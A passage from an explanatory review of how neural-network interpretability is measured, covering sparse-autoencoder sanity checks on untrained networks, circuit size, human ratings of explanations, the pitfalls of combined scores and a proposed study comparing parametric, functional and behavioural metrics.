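The published examples help to explain this. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responds to the word "trainers", whether it refers to tennis coaches, medical simulators or sports shoes. Another responds to "papers", whether it means sandpaper, essays or vehicle documents. An untrained network gives each token a fixed representation, so a feature can detect one word without the network having learned what the word means. Such a feature is easy to describe, and its activations are easy to predict.

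Random weights can also preserve the kind of structure that a sparse autoencoder looks for. Suppose the activations *h* combine two features with strengths *f*₁ and *f*₂:

*h* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂

Multiplying by any table of weights *W* gives

*Wh* = *f*₁(*Wd*₁) + *f*₂(*Wd*₂)

The multiplication changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so if only a few features were active before it, the same few are active after it. In experiments with small artificial networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers can also make activations sparser. They did not establish whether this or the structure of the text explains most of the result in Pythia.

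One simple statistic did separate the trained models from the random ones. It measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on a given token. The entropy is 0 for a feature that responds only to "trainers" and 3 for one that responds equally to eight tokens. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Entropy is not enough by itself, because the control had high entropy but poor descriptions.

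However, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automatic scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers. In another study, sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its words already correspond to concepts, most of which are absent from any given passage. Their result shows that a high average score is weak evidence of learned computation unless an untrained version scores much lower, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

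### Autoencoders with random parts

In a later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder and left the language model intact. They first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, each type explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were mainly the most frequent ones. A feature that occurs a thousandth as often as another contributes about a thousandth as much to the average error, so learning to represent it reduces that error very little.

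The researchers then trained autoencoders on real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, but kept the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or limited how far the decoder's directions could move from their starting values. The table compares these restricted autoencoders with fully trained ones.

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
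| Automatic score for descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most troubling for functional interpretability, because it is a test by intervention. However, the restricted autoencoders are only partly random, because the rest of the network still learns. In the version with limited movement, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Since 0.8² is 0.64, learning can supply up to 36% of a direction's squared length. Korznikov and colleagues therefore show that good results on these tests are not sufficient evidence of meaningful features, though the model may still contain them.

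These results also affect how newer scores should be interpreted. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that limits how many neurons can be active at once. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of its neurons, then used the descriptions to predict which new examples activated each neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width. Sparsity therefore explains more of the improvement than width does. Researchers could find out how much of the improvement is due to training by scoring an untrained model with the same limit on active neurons.

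### Circuit size and human readers

Gao and colleagues mainly scored their weight-sparse models by circuit size, which, unlike automatic scores, doesn't even involve descriptions. A circuit would have the same number of edges if nobody could say what any of its neurons represents.

A circuit with fewer edges can be harder to trace. Gao and colleagues considered their simplified bracket-counting circuit, which has 4 edges, harder to trace without examples of the task than their string-closing circuit, which has 9. The parts of the bracket-counting circuit have several hundred connections to the rest of the model, so a reader would first have to work out which four matter. The researchers had also simplified this circuit by hand, so its size partly reflects their own work.

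The people who studied these circuits had also designed the models and the tasks, so the day they spent on each does not show how long an outsider would need. A direct test would be to give outsiders circuits of different sizes and measure how accurately they predict the effect of an ablation after an hour of study. If the 16-fold reduction in edges made no difference to their accuracy, circuit size would be a poor proxy for understanding.

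Madsen and colleagues had eight outside readers rate names for 34 concepts, including deliberately wrong names for comparison. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 2.72 for the name of a different concept with a similar label and 2.08 for the name of one from a nearby subject. A wrong but related name can score well above the minimum of 1. The readers could tell good names from bad ones, but the study did not test whether the names helped them predict what the model would write.

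*Sparse Transformer* cites earlier research in which automatic scores closely matched people's assessments of neurons. This is evidence that a language model can replace a human rater, but it does not answer the objection from untrained networks, because a person would also find the "trainers" feature easy to describe.

Hong and Roth came closer to measuring understanding by asking people to predict GPT-4's answers, since a vague or irrelevant explanation can't improve predictions just by sounding sensible. The explanations they tested barely improved people's predictions.

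### Three models on three dimensions

The table shows the available results for three very different kinds of model. The Claude 4.5 models represent frontier models that can write a chain of thought.

| Model | Parametric | Functional | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model trained on Python | 15.0% of sampled non-zero weights pass the robust test | Circuits about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with similar loss | Two kinds of bracket error correctly forecast from a circuit |
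| Steerling-8B, with built-in concepts | Names fit their concepts' directions with an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 | Concepts account for 0.88 of the total size of the terms in an output score | None of the four metrics tests this |
| Claude 4.5 models | The per-weight test covered only four small networks | Written descriptions recover roughly 60–80% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's activations | The models' explanations achieve 30.2% of the possible improvement in an observer's forecasts |

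No column contains two numbers on the same scale, so readers cannot use the table to rank the models. Some entries also fit their columns only loosely. The rating of Steerling's concept names appears under parametric interpretability because the concept directions are learned weights, but it does not test the names on new text. The variance recovered from Claude Haiku 4.5 measures reconstruction, not the accuracy of the descriptions, which contain many false statements. The behavioural result for Claude concerns explanations of answers, so it does not show how informative the models' chains of thought are.

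Results in the same row do not always come from the same network. The sparse model in the per-weight test had about 99% of its weights at zero, while the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained had about 99.9%. Different research groups produced the two Claude results, using different inputs.

Steerling offers better evidence on whether the scores agree because Madsen and colleagues repeatedly measured the same model during its main training run. The share of the output passing through concepts rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but other tests showed problems that this score did not reflect. The fit between concepts and their names peaked in the first third of the run and then slipped. In the final third, the named and unnamed concepts became more entangled, and a late version did not respond reliably to steering with its concepts.

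Measures of the same dimension can also disagree, which is a problem because they should reflect the same quality. Reconstruction and feature recovery disagreed for Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders, and the two tests of exact patching disagreed in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

A low correlation between parametric and behavioural scores would not, by itself, show that either score is wrong, because a network can be interpretable on one dimension and not on another. A network that always answers "no" is completely predictable from outside, even if its weights are hard to read. Two networks can also carry out the same steps with weights of very different readability.

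### The problem with a combined score

A single overall score would make models easier to compare, but the result would depend on how its designers put the parts on a common scale. Take two imaginary models:

| | Weights explained | Circuit faithfulness | Gain in forecasts | Simple average | Average after setting the best result in each column to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15% | 80% | 20% | 38.3 | 81.4 |
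| Model B | 5% | 85% | 40% | 43.3 | 77.8 |

Model B has the higher simple average, but model A has the higher average after rescaling, even though the models are the same. Neither average would help someone choose between them. A user who can see only the outputs should prefer B, because its behaviour is easier to predict, while an engineer who needs to edit individual weights may prefer A.

A combined score would also hide trade-offs between metrics. In Madsen and colleagues' experiments, increasing model size and increasing the amount of training text improved different metrics, so no division of a fixed amount of computation between the two was best for all four metrics. A developer has to decide which metric matters most, just as Gao and colleagues had to weigh smaller circuits against better predictions.

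### A study that could test agreement

To compare the dimensions fairly, researchers would need to measure all of them on the same models and in the same units. One suitable unit is the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement in an observer's predictions that an explanation achieves. It can apply to all three dimensions if the observer predicts something different in each:

| Dimension | What the observer receives | What the observer predicts |
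|---|---|---|
| Parametric | A description of some weights | Which of two new passages the model will predict worse without those weights |
| Functional | An account of the model's steps | Which of two answers the model will give after a swap of activations |
| Behavioural | An explanation based only on inputs and outputs | Which of two answers the intact model will give to a new input |

The study could use three designs: ordinary dense models, weight-sparse models and models with built-in concepts. Training each design at two sizes, with four runs per size, would give 24 models. The models should have similar losses where possible, since two interpretability scores might otherwise correlate only because both rise with capability. With 24 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, compared with about 0.81 with six models. Models of the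 same design are likely to resemble one another, so the researchers should also calculate the correlations within each design.

All the models would need to use the same texts. The researchers would write explanations from one set of these texts, choose the best using a second, and test them on a third. A fourth set, from a different source, would be used to check whether the explanations still hold on unfamiliar text. The same people and the same language models would act as observers in all three tests, with equal time for each explanation and a different order for each observer.

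Two controls would address the failures described above. In the first, researchers would sometimes give observers a real explanation of other weights, another circuit or another model. If this mismatched explanation helps as much as the right one, the gain comes from general hints about the task. In the second, researchers would apply the parametric and functional tests to untrained copies of the models. These tests should show little gain if the scores reflect what training produced.

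Every measurement needs to be repeated because noise makes the scores seem to agree less than they do. Suppose real differences between models account for 50% of the variation in one score and 80% in another. Even if the underlying qualities were perfectly correlated, the expected correlation between the scores would be only √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63. Without repeated measurements, the researchers could mistake the effect of noise for real disagreement.

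Studies should report the results for people and language models separately. An explanation that helps a language model but not a person could still be useful for automatic monitoring, but it would be poor evidence that anyone understands the model being explained.
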